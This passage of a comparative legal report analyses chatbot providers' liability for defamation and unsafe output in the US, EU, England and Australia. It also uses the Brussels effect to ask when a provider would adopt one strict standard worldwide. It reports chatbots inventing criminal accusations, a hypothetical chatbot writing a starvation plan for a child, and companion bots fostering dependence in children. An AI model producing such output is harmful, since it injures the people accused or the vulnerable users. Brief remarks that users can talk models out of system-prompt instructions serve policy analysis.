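### England and Australia

English law reaches a similar result through its definitions. The hosting shield in regulation 19 covers information "provided by a recipient of the service", and a user who asks a chatbot about a café provides only the question. The section 5 defence requires a website operator to prove that it did not post the statement, which the operator of a bot account can hardly do. Section 10 steers claimants towards the author, and it uses an older definition of the author as the originator of the statement. A provider that deploys a chatbot to answer the public fits that definition better than anyone else involved.

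An English claimant does not have to prove negligence, so OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors, which helped it in Georgia, would not be a defence in London. The warnings would matter only if they changed how a reasonable reader understood the text. The serious harm requirement protects providers better, because a chatbot may give its answer to only one person, which makes such harm hard to prove. It would be easier to prove for a bot's post in a busy thread, or for an overview shown to everyone who searches for the café.

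Australia came close to an early test case. Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Victoria, had helped expose a bribery scandal at a banknote-printing company linked to the country's central bank. ChatGPT generated text that wrongly described him as one of the culprits and stated that he had gone to prison. In March 2023 Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice. He had dropped the matter by early 2024 without filing a claim, after a newer version of ChatGPT gave a correct account. OpenAI also blocked ChatGPT from producing his name for a time.

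The intermediary rules that most Australian states have since adopted would probably not have helped OpenAI. The complaints defence is unavailable to the originator of a statement, and on the natural reading a company originates an accusation that its model composes. The exemption for search engines covers a page's title, link, extract or image, not a newly written answer. Google could not rely on its victory in *Defteros* to defend such an answer either, because it won that case on the basis that it had taken no part in writing the article. The older defence of innocent dissemination also excludes authors and originators. As in England, the claimant would need to prove serious harm but not negligence.

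### How far the four systems diverge on generated output

The table shows the position of the company that displays or stores the content in each of the six products, including what is still uncertain.

| | United States | European Union | England and Wales | Australia, with the reforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted review | Shielded, even after a complaint | Shielded until it has knowledge and delays | Shielded on the usual conditions for hosts | Defence if it acts within seven days |
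| Summary of reviews | Unsettled, with a fair argument for a shield | Disputed between Munich and Berlin | Shield doubtful | Defence doubtful |
| Answer built from search results | Unsettled, and weak where the answer adds facts | No shield for invented facts in Munich | Shield doubtful | Outside the search exemption |
| Answer from the model alone | Probably no shield | Probably no shield | Probably no shield | Probably no defence |
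| Bot's post in a public thread | Probably no shield, unless the user dictated the content | Probably no shield | Probably no shield | Probably no defence |
| Repository of models | Probably shielded | Shielded until it has knowledge and delays | Shielded on similar terms | Probably exempt as storage |

Liability for hosted content differs most between the United States, which gives providers immunity, and Australia, which can hold them liable. That gap narrows sharply when the model itself writes the content. Section 230 might still protect an American provider whose product stays close to other people's text, and no other country offers equally broad protection. When the answer comes from the model alone, legal systems mostly agree that the provider has no immunity, but they differ on what the claimant must prove.

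If a chatbot falsely accused the café owner of theft, an American court would ask whether the provider had been careless and whether anyone would have believed the accusation, and the provider could win on both points, as OpenAI did. A German court following the Munich judgment could order the provider to stop repeating the accusation, regardless of fault. In London or Sydney, it would not matter how careful the provider had been, and the owner's main difficulty would be showing that enough people had seen the answer for it to do serious harm.

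## Safety duties and product liability outside the shields

Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl asks a chatbot how to go without food for a week and hide it from her parents. It writes her a plan, and she ends up in hospital. Defamation law doesn't help her because the answer harmed her health, not her reputation. But a regulator may be able to act against the provider for running an unsafe service, and her family may be able to sue it for supplying an unsafe product.

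Neither safety duties nor product liability depends mainly on who wrote the content, so a provider with a full shield may still owe safety duties. A provider without a shield still wins in court if the claimant cannot prove a defect or a link to the injury. The four legal systems differ more on whether a safety regulator has any power over a chatbot and whether software counts as a product than on immunity for a model's own answers.

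### The chatbots that Britain's Online Safety Act leaves out

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Services covered by the Act must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from some lawful material, including pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The illegal content duties took effect in March 2025 and the children's duties in July 2025. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act gives injured users no general right to damages when a service breaches these duties.

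Parliament defined the Act's scope by kinds of service familiar before chatbots became popular. This left a gap that became obvious in January 2026, when people used the Grok account on X to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained why it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service.

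A chatbot falls entirely outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, it does not search multiple websites or databases to answer them, and it cannot generate pornography. If it fails one of these conditions, the Act covers only the output that condition concerns. If users can share its output with other users, the illegal content and children's duties apply to the shared material. If it runs such searches, the same duties apply to what people encounter in or through the results. If it can generate pornography, the provider must use highly effective age checks to keep children from it, but this capability triggers no other duties.

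The girl's case shows how odd this boundary is. The provider has a duty to protect children from the eating plan if the chatbot searched several websites before writing it, because the plan is then search content. The provider has no such duty if the model wrote the same plan unaided in a private conversation. For the same reason, Ofcom could examine only whether xAI had complied with the age-check rules on pornography.

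Parliament responded in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 248 adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act, which lets the Secretary of State amend that Act by regulations. The new section defines an AI service as any internet service that can generate AI content, however small a part of the service that content is, which would cover a one-to-one chatbot. The regulations could give AI service providers the same duties on illegal content as social networks and search engines, require them to report child sexual abuse material, and extend Ofcom's power to fine them. They could also apply to providers outside the UK, under a test equivalent to the existing one for a service's links with the country.

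Section 216A took effect at Royal Assent in the first half of 2026, but it only grants a power to make regulations. Providers' duties do not change until regulations are in force, and the Act sets no deadline for making them. By 31 December 2026, the Secretary of State must either put draft regulations before Parliament or report to it on progress.

The power is also narrow, because regulations must aim to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit "priority offences", the Act's list of serious crimes such as terrorism and child sexual abuse. An eating plan may fall into neither category. Encouraging someone to seriously harm themselves is a crime in England, but the offence requires intent, and a court would struggle to find that a model had any. Ministers can rewrite the Act's provisions on bots and automated tools, which could make it easier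 to classify such output as illegal. But they cannot use section 216A simply to extend the duties on lawful but harmful content to every chatbot that children use.

### Australia's codes and its new duty of care

Australia's regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has been regulating chatbots directly for longer. In October 2025 it sent legal notices to the companies behind four AI companion services, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. It asked how they protected children from sexually explicit conversations and from content on suicide and self-harm (eSafety Commissioner, *eSafety requires providers of AI companion chatbots to explain*, 2025).

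Binding rules followed on 9 March 2026, when the Age-Restricted Material Codes took effect, according to MLex's *Australia introduces age checks for AI-companion chatbots, porn sites* (2026). Technology companies drafted the nine codes under the Online Safety Act, and the regulator, eSafety, registered them, which made them enforceable. They cover pornography, high-impact violence, and material that instructs people in self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. According to eSafety's factsheet *Age-Restricted Material Codes*, an AI chatbot must check users' ages if it can generate such material and lacks appropriate safeguards. A provider can therefore avoid age checks by making its model reliably refuse to generate this material. A provider that does need age checks can choose the method and need not ask for government identity documents.

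A company that breaches a direction to comply faces a maximum penalty of A$49.5 million. A provider can usually expect an order to fix the problem before a fine of that size. The regulator pursues systemic failures rather than individual incidents, so the girl's eating plan would count mainly as evidence that the safeguards did not work. But the codes cover her situation, and they treat an answer from the model alone like any other.

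On 25 November 2026 Parliament went much further and passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, 2026). The Act sets minimum safety standards for social media, games, apps and AI chatbots, exempts low-risk websites, and will replace the industry codes. Its central duty is to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment" (Information Age, *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions*, 2026). Providers must also assess their risks in writing every year and strengthen protections for under-18s against pornography and material about suicide and eating disorders (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, 2026).

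The provision on chatbots and children began as an amendment by Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House. After the final vote, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) summarised it as a bar on chatbots building emotional intimacy with children. The wording the House approved in October is narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), it covers only chatbot behaviour that both "simulates emotional intimacy" and leads a child to rely on the chatbot instead of on other people. A homework assistant with a warm manner would not meet this description, but a companion that says it loves a child and urges the child to stay in and talk probably would. Children may still use chatbots (Telecompaper, *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*).

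The maximum fine is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. The percentage is larger for any company with revenue above about A$2.2 billion. A provider with revenue of A$10 billion could be fined up to A$500 million, about ten times the maximum under the codes. For smaller companies the maximum is the fixed amount, so a companion app with revenue of A$50 million could in principle be fined more than twice its revenue.

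The Greens, a minor party whose votes the government needed in the Senate, also obtained a right for individuals and groups to sue. In a university press release quoted in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026), Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, argues that regulators' fines may not always be enough to change the behaviour of the largest companies and that private claims make companies more directly accountable. *Australia chatbot liability* (Called It, 2026) sets out the conditions, relying partly on another outlet's reading of the bill. Claimants must show that the provider breached its duty and that the breach substantially contributed to their harm. A court can award damages, including for emotional distress, or order the provider to change its conduct or apologise. According to the bill's explanatory memorandum, a single harmful interaction does not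 by itself prove a breach.

The duty and the right to sue both start twelve months after Royal Assent, so neither applies before late November 2027. They may not last long, because opposition leader Angus Taylor has promised to repeal the Act if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador, David Brat, objected that vaguely defined harms with heavy penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. The objection has some merit for general-purpose chatbots, because "appropriate action" gives a provider little guidance on how often its model may get a hard question wrong. It is weaker against the provision on emotional dependence, which describes the conduct it targets fairly precisely.

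### Whether ChatGPT counts as a search engine in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act combines the liability exemptions with safety duties, and its heaviest duties apply to very large online platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates based on their having at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union. These services must assess systemic risks every year, including risks to children and to users' physical and mental wellbeing, take steps to reduce them, and pay for independent audits. The duties start four months after designation, and the Commission can fine a service up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

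OpenAI has reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold. In early 2026 the Commission was still deciding whether to designate it. The main difficulty is classification, because the Act regulates intermediaries, and a chatbot that answers from its own model is hard to describe as one. Designating only the search feature would draw a boundary like Ofcom's, where duties apply when ChatGPT searches the web and may not apply when it doesn't. The Commission could also treat the product as a single service, since users seldom know which mode produced an answer.

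How a service is classified also affects liability. A provider that persuades a court that its AI answers are search results, as Google tried to do in Munich, strengthens its claim to the hosting exemption but makes it harder to deny that the search engine duties apply. A provider that argues that its chatbot is not an intermediary avoids those duties but gives up the exemption.

Without designation, the girl's family would get little help from the Digital Services Act. Article 28 requires online platforms to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security, but a chatbot that only holds private conversations is not an online platform under the Act. Article 54 gives users a right to seek compensation, but only when a provider has breached a duty the Act imposes on it.

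The EU's AI Act covers some of the gap. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age in a way that distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. An AI companion designed to keep lonely children talking might violate the ban, but one bad answer about food would be hard to describe as exploitation.

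### Software as a product

Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for injuries that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. The EU's 1985 rules define a product as a physical object or electricity. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, also counts software as a product, however the user obtains it, and treats a company that develops an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless its developer supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A chatbot already on the market by then stays under the old rules until its provider substantially modifies it, which is unlikely to take long for a leading chatbot.

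A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the group it is meant for and its ability to keep learning after sale. Damage includes death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, and loss of private property or data. The directive does not cover harm to reputation, so the café owner could not use it to sue over a chatbot's false accusation.

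The rules on evidence may matter more to an AI claim than the definition, because a family cannot inspect a model's training or the provider's safety tests. If the family presents a plausible case, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the provider refuses. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Providers can rebut these presumptions, but they cannot contract out of liability. If a provider has no base in the EU, the claimant can sue its importer or authorised representative there.

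A provider's best defense is that the directive covers software but not information. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, exclude the content of digital files such as e-books. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice held that the old directive did not cover inaccurate health advice printed in an Austrian newspaper, because the advice was a service, separate from the newspaper as a physical object. The article had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction.

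The comparison only partly works for a chatbot, because producing answers is its purpose, while a newspaper can be sound even if its health column is foolish. The girl's family could also avoid relying on the plan's content by alleging that the software could not detect that it was talking to a child, or that a filter for eating disorders failed. Their case looks weaker if the chatbot had good safeguards and simply made a mistake, because the complaint would then be about the advice itself. No court has yet interpreted the new directive on this point.

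In 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a companion to the Product Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a provider's negligence had caused an AI system's harmful output, and would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. People whose losses the Product Liability Directive does not cover, such as harm to their reputation, must therefore rely on each member state's negligence law.

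Britain still uses the older definition of a product. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies strict liability to goods and electricity, and a chatbot on a website is probably neither. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, began reviewing the Act in 2025. Australia's consumer law has listed computer software among goods since 2011, and in 2016 a federal judge applied that definition to games downloaded from the American company Valve. A chatbot provider could still argue that it supplies a service, since users never receive a copy of the model.

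### American suits over chatbots and teenagers

Families in the United States have made the most use of product claims against AI providers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in a Florida federal court in October 2024, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months talking with characters on Character.AI. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had ties to the technology. Her complaint alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no adequate way to report problems and failed to filter out indecent content.

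The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects the characters' words as speech and that an app of this kind is not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue, in a ruling that did not involve Section 230. She held that Character.AI was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

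Conway's line between design and expression resembles the European line between software and information, and providers will challenge it in the same way. Almost any complaint about an answer can be rewritten as a complaint about a missing filter. If courts accept every such rewriting, little protection for expression remains. If they accept none, they can never find a chatbot defective, however carelessly its maker built it. The strongest design claims concern choices that would be dangerous whatever the chatbot wrote, such as omitting age checks.

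*Garcia* never resolved this question. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms they did not publish. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling, which does not bind other judges. By November, Called It reported, 42 state attorneys general were in bankruptcy court trying to stop a proposed auction of Character.AI's stored chats.

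The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California state court that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's plans and that the company released the model without adequate safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Raine had broken its terms of use, that ChatGPT had directed him more than a hundred times to seek help, and that Section 230 barred the claims. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

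California's product liability law favors claimants. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if it caused the injury and the manufacturer cannot prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. To meet that burden of proof, an AI provider would need to disclose its own safety research. Since January 2026, a state law has also barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

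Recent cases against social media companies suggest how juries and state governments may treat such claims. Information Age reports that a California jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had designed platforms that are dangerous for young people, and that Meta later agreed to pay US$18 billion to settle claims by several states. Those companies could argue that the content came from other users. That defence is weaker for an AI provider, though it may have a better argument that its product's benefits outweigh the risks.

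### State chatbot laws

Congress has passed no general safety duty for chatbots, so the statutory duties come from the states. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes customer service bots and some video game characters. The definition depends on what the system can do, not how the provider markets it, so it may include general assistants such as ChatGPT.

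Under SB 243, an operator must have a protocol to prevent content on suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express such thoughts to crisis services. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is an AI. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees.

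The knowledge requirement weakens the protection for minors because an operator that never asks users' ages has fewer duties to them than one that does. The Australian codes create the opposite incentive. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, avoids the problem by requiring crisis protocols and regular reminders for users of all ages. The state attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and users cannot sue under it.

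### One answer to a child in four places

The table sets out who is covered, what they must do, the possible penalty and the start date.

| Rule | Who is covered | Main obligation | Maximum penalty or remedy | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Chatbots that let users share output, search several sites or can make pornography | Reduce illegal content and protect children, or check ages for pornography | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | In stages during 2025 |
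| UK section 216A | Any service that can generate AI content, if regulations say so | Possible duties on illegal content | Possible Ofcom fines | When regulations take effect |
| Australian codes | Chatbots able to generate age-restricted material | Effective safeguards or age checks | A$49.5 million for breaching a direction | 9 March 2026 |
| Australian Digital Duty of Care Act | Online services, including chatbots, except low-risk ones | Appropriate action on safety, with annual risk assessments | A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, and damages | Twelve months after Royal Assent |
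| EU Digital Services Act, top tier | Designated services with 45 million EU users | Assess and reduce systemic risks | 6% of worldwide turnover | Four months after designation |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Commercial makers of software, and their EU importers | Compensate for injury from defects | Damages without an EU cap | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Crisis protocol, disclosure and extra protection for known minors | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | 1 January 2026 |
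| New York companion law | Operators of AI companions | Crisis protocol and regular reminders | $15,000 a day | November 2025 |

If the girl lives in Leeds and the model wrote her eating plan without searching the web, the provider faces little legal risk. It has no safety duty that Ofcom could enforce, and regulations under section 216A would help only if the plan were illegal content. Her family could sue for negligence, but they would have to persuade an English court that the provider owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care. They would probably have to do so without knowing how the provider had tested the model.

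In Sydney, the codes already cover instructions for disordered eating, and the regulator could order the provider to add safeguards or age checks. A fine for this one answer is unlikely. The family could sue under the new Act, starting with the plan, but they would also need evidence of a wider failure, such as a provider that had never tested its model on eating disorder questions. Claimants have until their twenty-first birthday or six years after the harm, whichever is later, so the girl would have almost seven years to sue.

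In Munich, the family could claim under the new directive once it applies to the chatbot, without having to prove carelessness. The directive covers a hospital stay for starvation as an injury, and the provider would have to hand over relevant evidence or face a presumption that its product was defective. Compensation would probably be modest, since German courts award far less for pain and suffering than American juries do. The provider would worry more that many families could bring the same claim.

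In San Francisco, the provider could raise Section 230 and the First Amendment as defenses, and either might succeed. If it lost the motion to dismiss, it would face discovery into its safety testing, then a jury that could award punitive damages on top of the cost of the girl's treatment. SB 243 would add a claim if the chatbot counts as a companion and the plan counts as self-harm content. A provider probably stands to lose the most from this answer in an American court, even though American law gives a review site the strongest protection against the café owner's complaint.

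## When a provider withdraws, adapts by country or adopts one standard

A provider that offers one chatbot in Leeds, Sydney, Munich and San Francisco is subject to four bodies of law. It can withdraw from a country where the legal risk is too high, or offer a different version there. It can adopt a strictest-rule standard, giving everyone a version strict enough for the most demanding country. It can also keep one permissive chatbot everywhere and pay the resulting claims and fines.

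The law professor Anu Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that EU rules can become global rules through market forces alone, without treaties or other countries' cooperation. Critics of globalisation had expected countries to relax their standards to attract business, but in her account the opposite often happens. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) describes two stages. In the de facto Brussels effect, a multinational company applies the EU rule to all its customers because one product is cheaper than several. Companies that have done this have a reason to lobby their own governments to impose the rule on local competitors. If those governments agree, the result is a de jure Brussels effect.

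People often use the term loosely. In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf separates four effects that the term covers, one of which is the direct application of EU law to companies abroad. An American provider that follows EU law for its users in Munich is only obeying a law that binds it. If it treats users in Ohio the same way when no law there requires it, that is a de facto effect.

### Bradford's five conditions applied to a chatbot

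Bradford's theory applies only when five conditions hold at once: a large market, the capacity to regulate, a preference for strict rules, targets that cannot move away, and products that a company cannot cheaply vary by country.

A market's influence on a company depends on its size relative to the company's sales elsewhere and to the cost of adjusting. An EU directive on recyclable car parts affected Korean and Japanese carmakers but had little effect on American ones, which sold almost no cars in Europe. The EU is large enough to matter to a chatbot provider. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) puts its share of the world AI market at no less than 15%. Australia is too small on its own, and the UK probably is too.

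Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, thinks digital services are more exposed to EU rules than goods are. In Competition Policy International's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025), he reports that Meta earns 22% of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24%. An exporter that leaves Europe can sell its goods in another country, but an online service that can add users at almost no cost gains no extra capacity to sell elsewhere, so it loses the European revenue. This argument is weaker for chatbots than for social networks, because every answer uses computing power, and a provider that is short of chips can use the computing power it saves in Europe to serve people elsewhere.

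Regulatory capacity means the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that ignore them. The EU, the UK and Australia can all impose large fines. But Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that the EU would have enough people to enforce its AI Act. The European Commission expected each member state to hire between one and 25 extra staff for the Act. Liability law depends less on regulators, because injured people bring the claims. The United States has regulatory capacity mainly through its courts.

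It is hard to say which country has the strictest rules. English and Australian law is tougher on accusations invented by a chatbot, while an American jury may award the most damages for a dangerous answer to a child. Bradford anticipated that when countries are strict about different things, a company that cannot separate its markets may end up stricter than any single regulator requires. Its chatbot would meet both Australia's rule on emotional dependence and the Munich ruling on invented accusations, though neither place requires both.

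A target is inelastic if it cannot escape a rule by moving. Capital moves easily, so a high tax on financial transactions may only send traders elsewhere, but consumers seldom emigrate to avoid product rules. A provider can move its headquarters, but *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes the view that the AI Act can bind providers with an impact on the EU market wherever they are located. The paper also describes possible ways around the Act, such as placing a human decision-maker between an AI system and the use of its output in the EU. Business customers are more mobile than consumers because they can move some operations out of the EU, though Siegmann and Anderljung expect the expense to deter most of them.

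The last condition, non-divisibility, decides whether a company that obeys the EU rule in Europe also applies it elsewhere. Bradford describes economic, legal and technical kinds. Chemicals are economically hard to divide, and Dow Chemical made all its production comply with EU chemicals law because separate production lines cost too much. Mergers are legally indivisible. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal failed despite American approval, because two companies cannot merge on only one continent. Technical non-divisibility arises when a company has no practical way to separate its users or data by region. Bradford notes that this kind may not last, because companies gain from inventing ways to divide their products.

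Some products are easy to vary by country. Film distributors sold DVDs with region codes, and an employer can follow European rules on working hours in Europe without offering the same hours elsewhere. Some parts of a chatbot are just as easy to vary, but others are hard to separate by country.

### Dividing a chatbot layer by layer

Siegmann and Anderljung call splitting a product into versions "forking". Forking early, in the data or the training, duplicates the most expensive work, while forking late changes only the product's surface. After a change in European rules, for example, Tesla used a software update to reduce what its Autopilot driving system could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

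Training data is the hardest layer to vary by country. A provider that wanted a German model trained without certain text would have to train a second model from the beginning. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and leading models have since become far more expensive. Changing the data would also do little to reduce liability, because a model trained without the café owner's name could still compose a false accusation. Legal pressure on training data comes mainly from copyright and privacy law, so a provider that changes its data worldwide is probably not responding to intermediary liability. A rule that required training on local data would prevent a worldwide standard, because each country would need its own model.

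Post-training is further training that teaches a model how to behave, including what to refuse. A provider can post-train a stricter copy for one country at a fraction of the cost of the original training, but it must test and document that copy separately and repeat the work for every new model. The copy also needs its own share of the servers, which may sit idle at night if the country is small. So a provider that trains its model to refuse to write eating plans for children will usually keep that behaviour everywhere, unless customers elsewhere dislike it.

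The system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Writing a different one for each country costs almost nothing, and a single line can instruct the model not to accuse named people of crimes. But the model may fail to follow an instruction in a long conversation, and users can sometimes persuade it to disregard one, so a strict system prompt reduces legal risk less than strict post-training does.

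Output filters are separate programs that check a question or an answer and block it if it breaks a rule. They are almost as easy to vary by country, since the provider only has to change a list or a threshold. OpenAI used a crude filter of this kind to stop ChatGPT from producing the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. But if a court orders worldwide removal, as EU law permits, the provider has to apply the filter everywhere, even if limiting it to one country would be easy.

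Account and age checks are easy to confine to one country. A provider may pay for each check and lose users who refuse it, so its costs rise with every country it adds. Companies will therefore seldom apply such checks worldwide just because one country requires them. The wording of a rule also affects whether its effects reach other countries. The Australian codes accept either age checks or reliable safeguards. A provider that chooses checks will probably confine them to Australia, while one that trains its model to refuse will probably change the product for everyone.

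Terms of service are the cheapest part of an AI service to vary by country, since setting a different minimum age or governing law takes little more than a lawyer's time. They also protect the provider least, because they cannot exclude liability under the EU's new product liability rules, and regulators look at what the chatbot does.

All these variations require the provider to know where the user is. Providers usually look up the internet address of the user's device, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected such a good-faith check to be cheap and legally sufficient. A virtual private network (VPN) gets around this check by sending traffic through a server in another country, so that a teenager in Sydney appears to be in Los Angeles. The provider can look for other evidence, such as the country of a payment card or an app store account, but free users may supply neither. Blocking VPNs would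 shut out employees whose companies require them. If regulators ask only for reasonable steps, a provider can accept that some users will reach the wrong version. If regulators hold it responsible for every local user who does, separating the markets becomes much less valuable.

VPNs also make withdrawal less effective, because some users in the country keep using the service through them. The provider may still face some of the legal risk if a regulator decides that it serves those users.

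### Forecasts from 2022 and later criticism

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecasts in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared and while the AI Act was still a draft. They expected the strongest de facto effect in products such as medical devices, which companies already tend to sell in one version worldwide. They thought an effect was likely for some general-purpose models, mainly if compliance required changes early in training. They expected little effect from rules that a company could meet with a label, unless customers came to see the label as a sign of quality. They also guessed that companies would apply much of the Digital Services Act only in Europe, because doing so would be cheap.

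They made no firm forecast about liability. Outsiders can rarely see whether a company changed a product because it feared lawsuits. A model developer that is far from the end user may prefer to buy insurance, raise prices or shift the risk to its customers by contract instead of changing the product. The EU's old product liability rules had produced only 798 known court claims between 2000 and 2016, so companies may have had little reason to react. They did predict that if liability falls on the model developer and leads it to change the training, the change will probably spread worldwide. If liability falls on deployers, or leads only to changes in the interface, the change will probably stay local. The record of AI products since 2022 can be used to test that prediction.

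Some later writers also doubt that other governments will copy the AI Act. Network Law Review's *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* expects limited influence, and *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, finds similar laws in Peru and similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil. These findings concern the de jure effect, and a provider can apply one standard worldwide even if no other government copies the Act. They still matter to its decision because a strict product is more profitable when more countries require it.

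Meyers's criticism bears more directly on AI. Companies risk their reputation if they give Europeans a better service than everyone else, which helps EU rules spread. But when a rule annoys users, applying it elsewhere would drive customers away. After EU competition cases, Microsoft offered a version of Windows without its media player, but only in Europe. By this reasoning, companies would apply a filter worldwide if it stops a chatbot from falsely accusing people of crimes, but not if it makes the chatbot refuse ordinary questions about crime.

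*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects that the theory began as a description but became a claim that European rules deserve to govern, with corporate compliance taken as proof. That criticism is fair to some politicians but not to Bradford's 2014 article, which states that its purpose is descriptive, sets aside whether strict rules are desirable, and portrays companies as reluctant to comply.

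Supporters of the theory can cite a survey of company disclosures, but it is weak evidence for a de facto effect. The Thomson Reuters Foundation studied 2,973 companies worldwide and found that 47% of those citing the AI Act had headquarters outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). Foreign companies with EU customers may have to follow the Act anyway, and the foundation itself calls the effect "not yet broad-based". The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect* (2026) adds that a mention in a company's policies does not show that the Act protects anyone.

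### A simple model of the choice

Siegmann and Anderljung compare the profit from selling the EU-compliant product abroad with the profit from selling a separate version there, after subtracting the cost of maintaining both. They assume the company complies with the law in every market. Liability is less predictable, so this report adds the expected cost of claims and fines to their calculation.

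Let *R* be a provider's revenue in a market if its chatbot is permissive, and *s* the share of that revenue it loses if the chatbot is strict. Let *p* be the chance that a court or regulator acts against the provider in a given year, and *L* the loss if that happens. The market is worth *R* − *pL* with a permissive design and *R*(1 − *s*) − *pL* with a strict one, where strictness lowers *p*, *L* or both. Maintaining a second version costs *F*.

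Suppose the provider has a strict product and is considering a permissive variant for a lenient market. The variant is profitable only if the revenue it saves there, *sR*, minus the extra legal cost, exceeds *F*.

The figures in the table are invented. They are in millions a year, with *s* at 10% and *F* at 5.

| | US | EU | UK | Australia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue if permissive | 100 | 60 | 20 | 8 | 188 |
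| Expected legal cost if permissive | 10 | 30 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Expected legal cost if strict | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Value if permissive | 90 | 30 | 8 | −4 | 124 |
| Value if strict | 87 | 49 | 16 | 5.2 | 157.2 |

A permissive chatbot offered everywhere earns 124, or 128 if the provider leaves Australia, where the chatbot would lose money. One strict product earns 157.2, and more than half of the improvement comes from the EU.

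The permissive design earns more only in the United States. Keeping a permissive variant there saves 10 in revenue and adds 7 in legal costs, a gain of 3, but the variant itself costs 5. Total earnings would fall to 155.2. Americans therefore get the strict chatbot, although the provider would have given them a permissive one if it served no other country. This is a de facto Brussels effect. The two options earn the same when strictness loses 12% of revenue, because the variant then saves 12 and costs 7 plus 5. Above 12%, the provider keeps a permissive variant for the United States.

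The cost of a variant depends on the layer where the provider makes the split. If it can produce the American version by changing a system prompt and a filter setting, *F* is close to zero, and splitting ties with the single strict product at a 7% loss. At a 10% loss, splitting would earn 160.2, more than the single product. But prompts and filters are less reliable than post-training. If using them alone to make the product strict added 3 to the provider's legal costs across the EU, the UK and Australia, the advantage would disappear. If the split required a separately trained model and *F* were 20, the two options would tie at a 27% loss.

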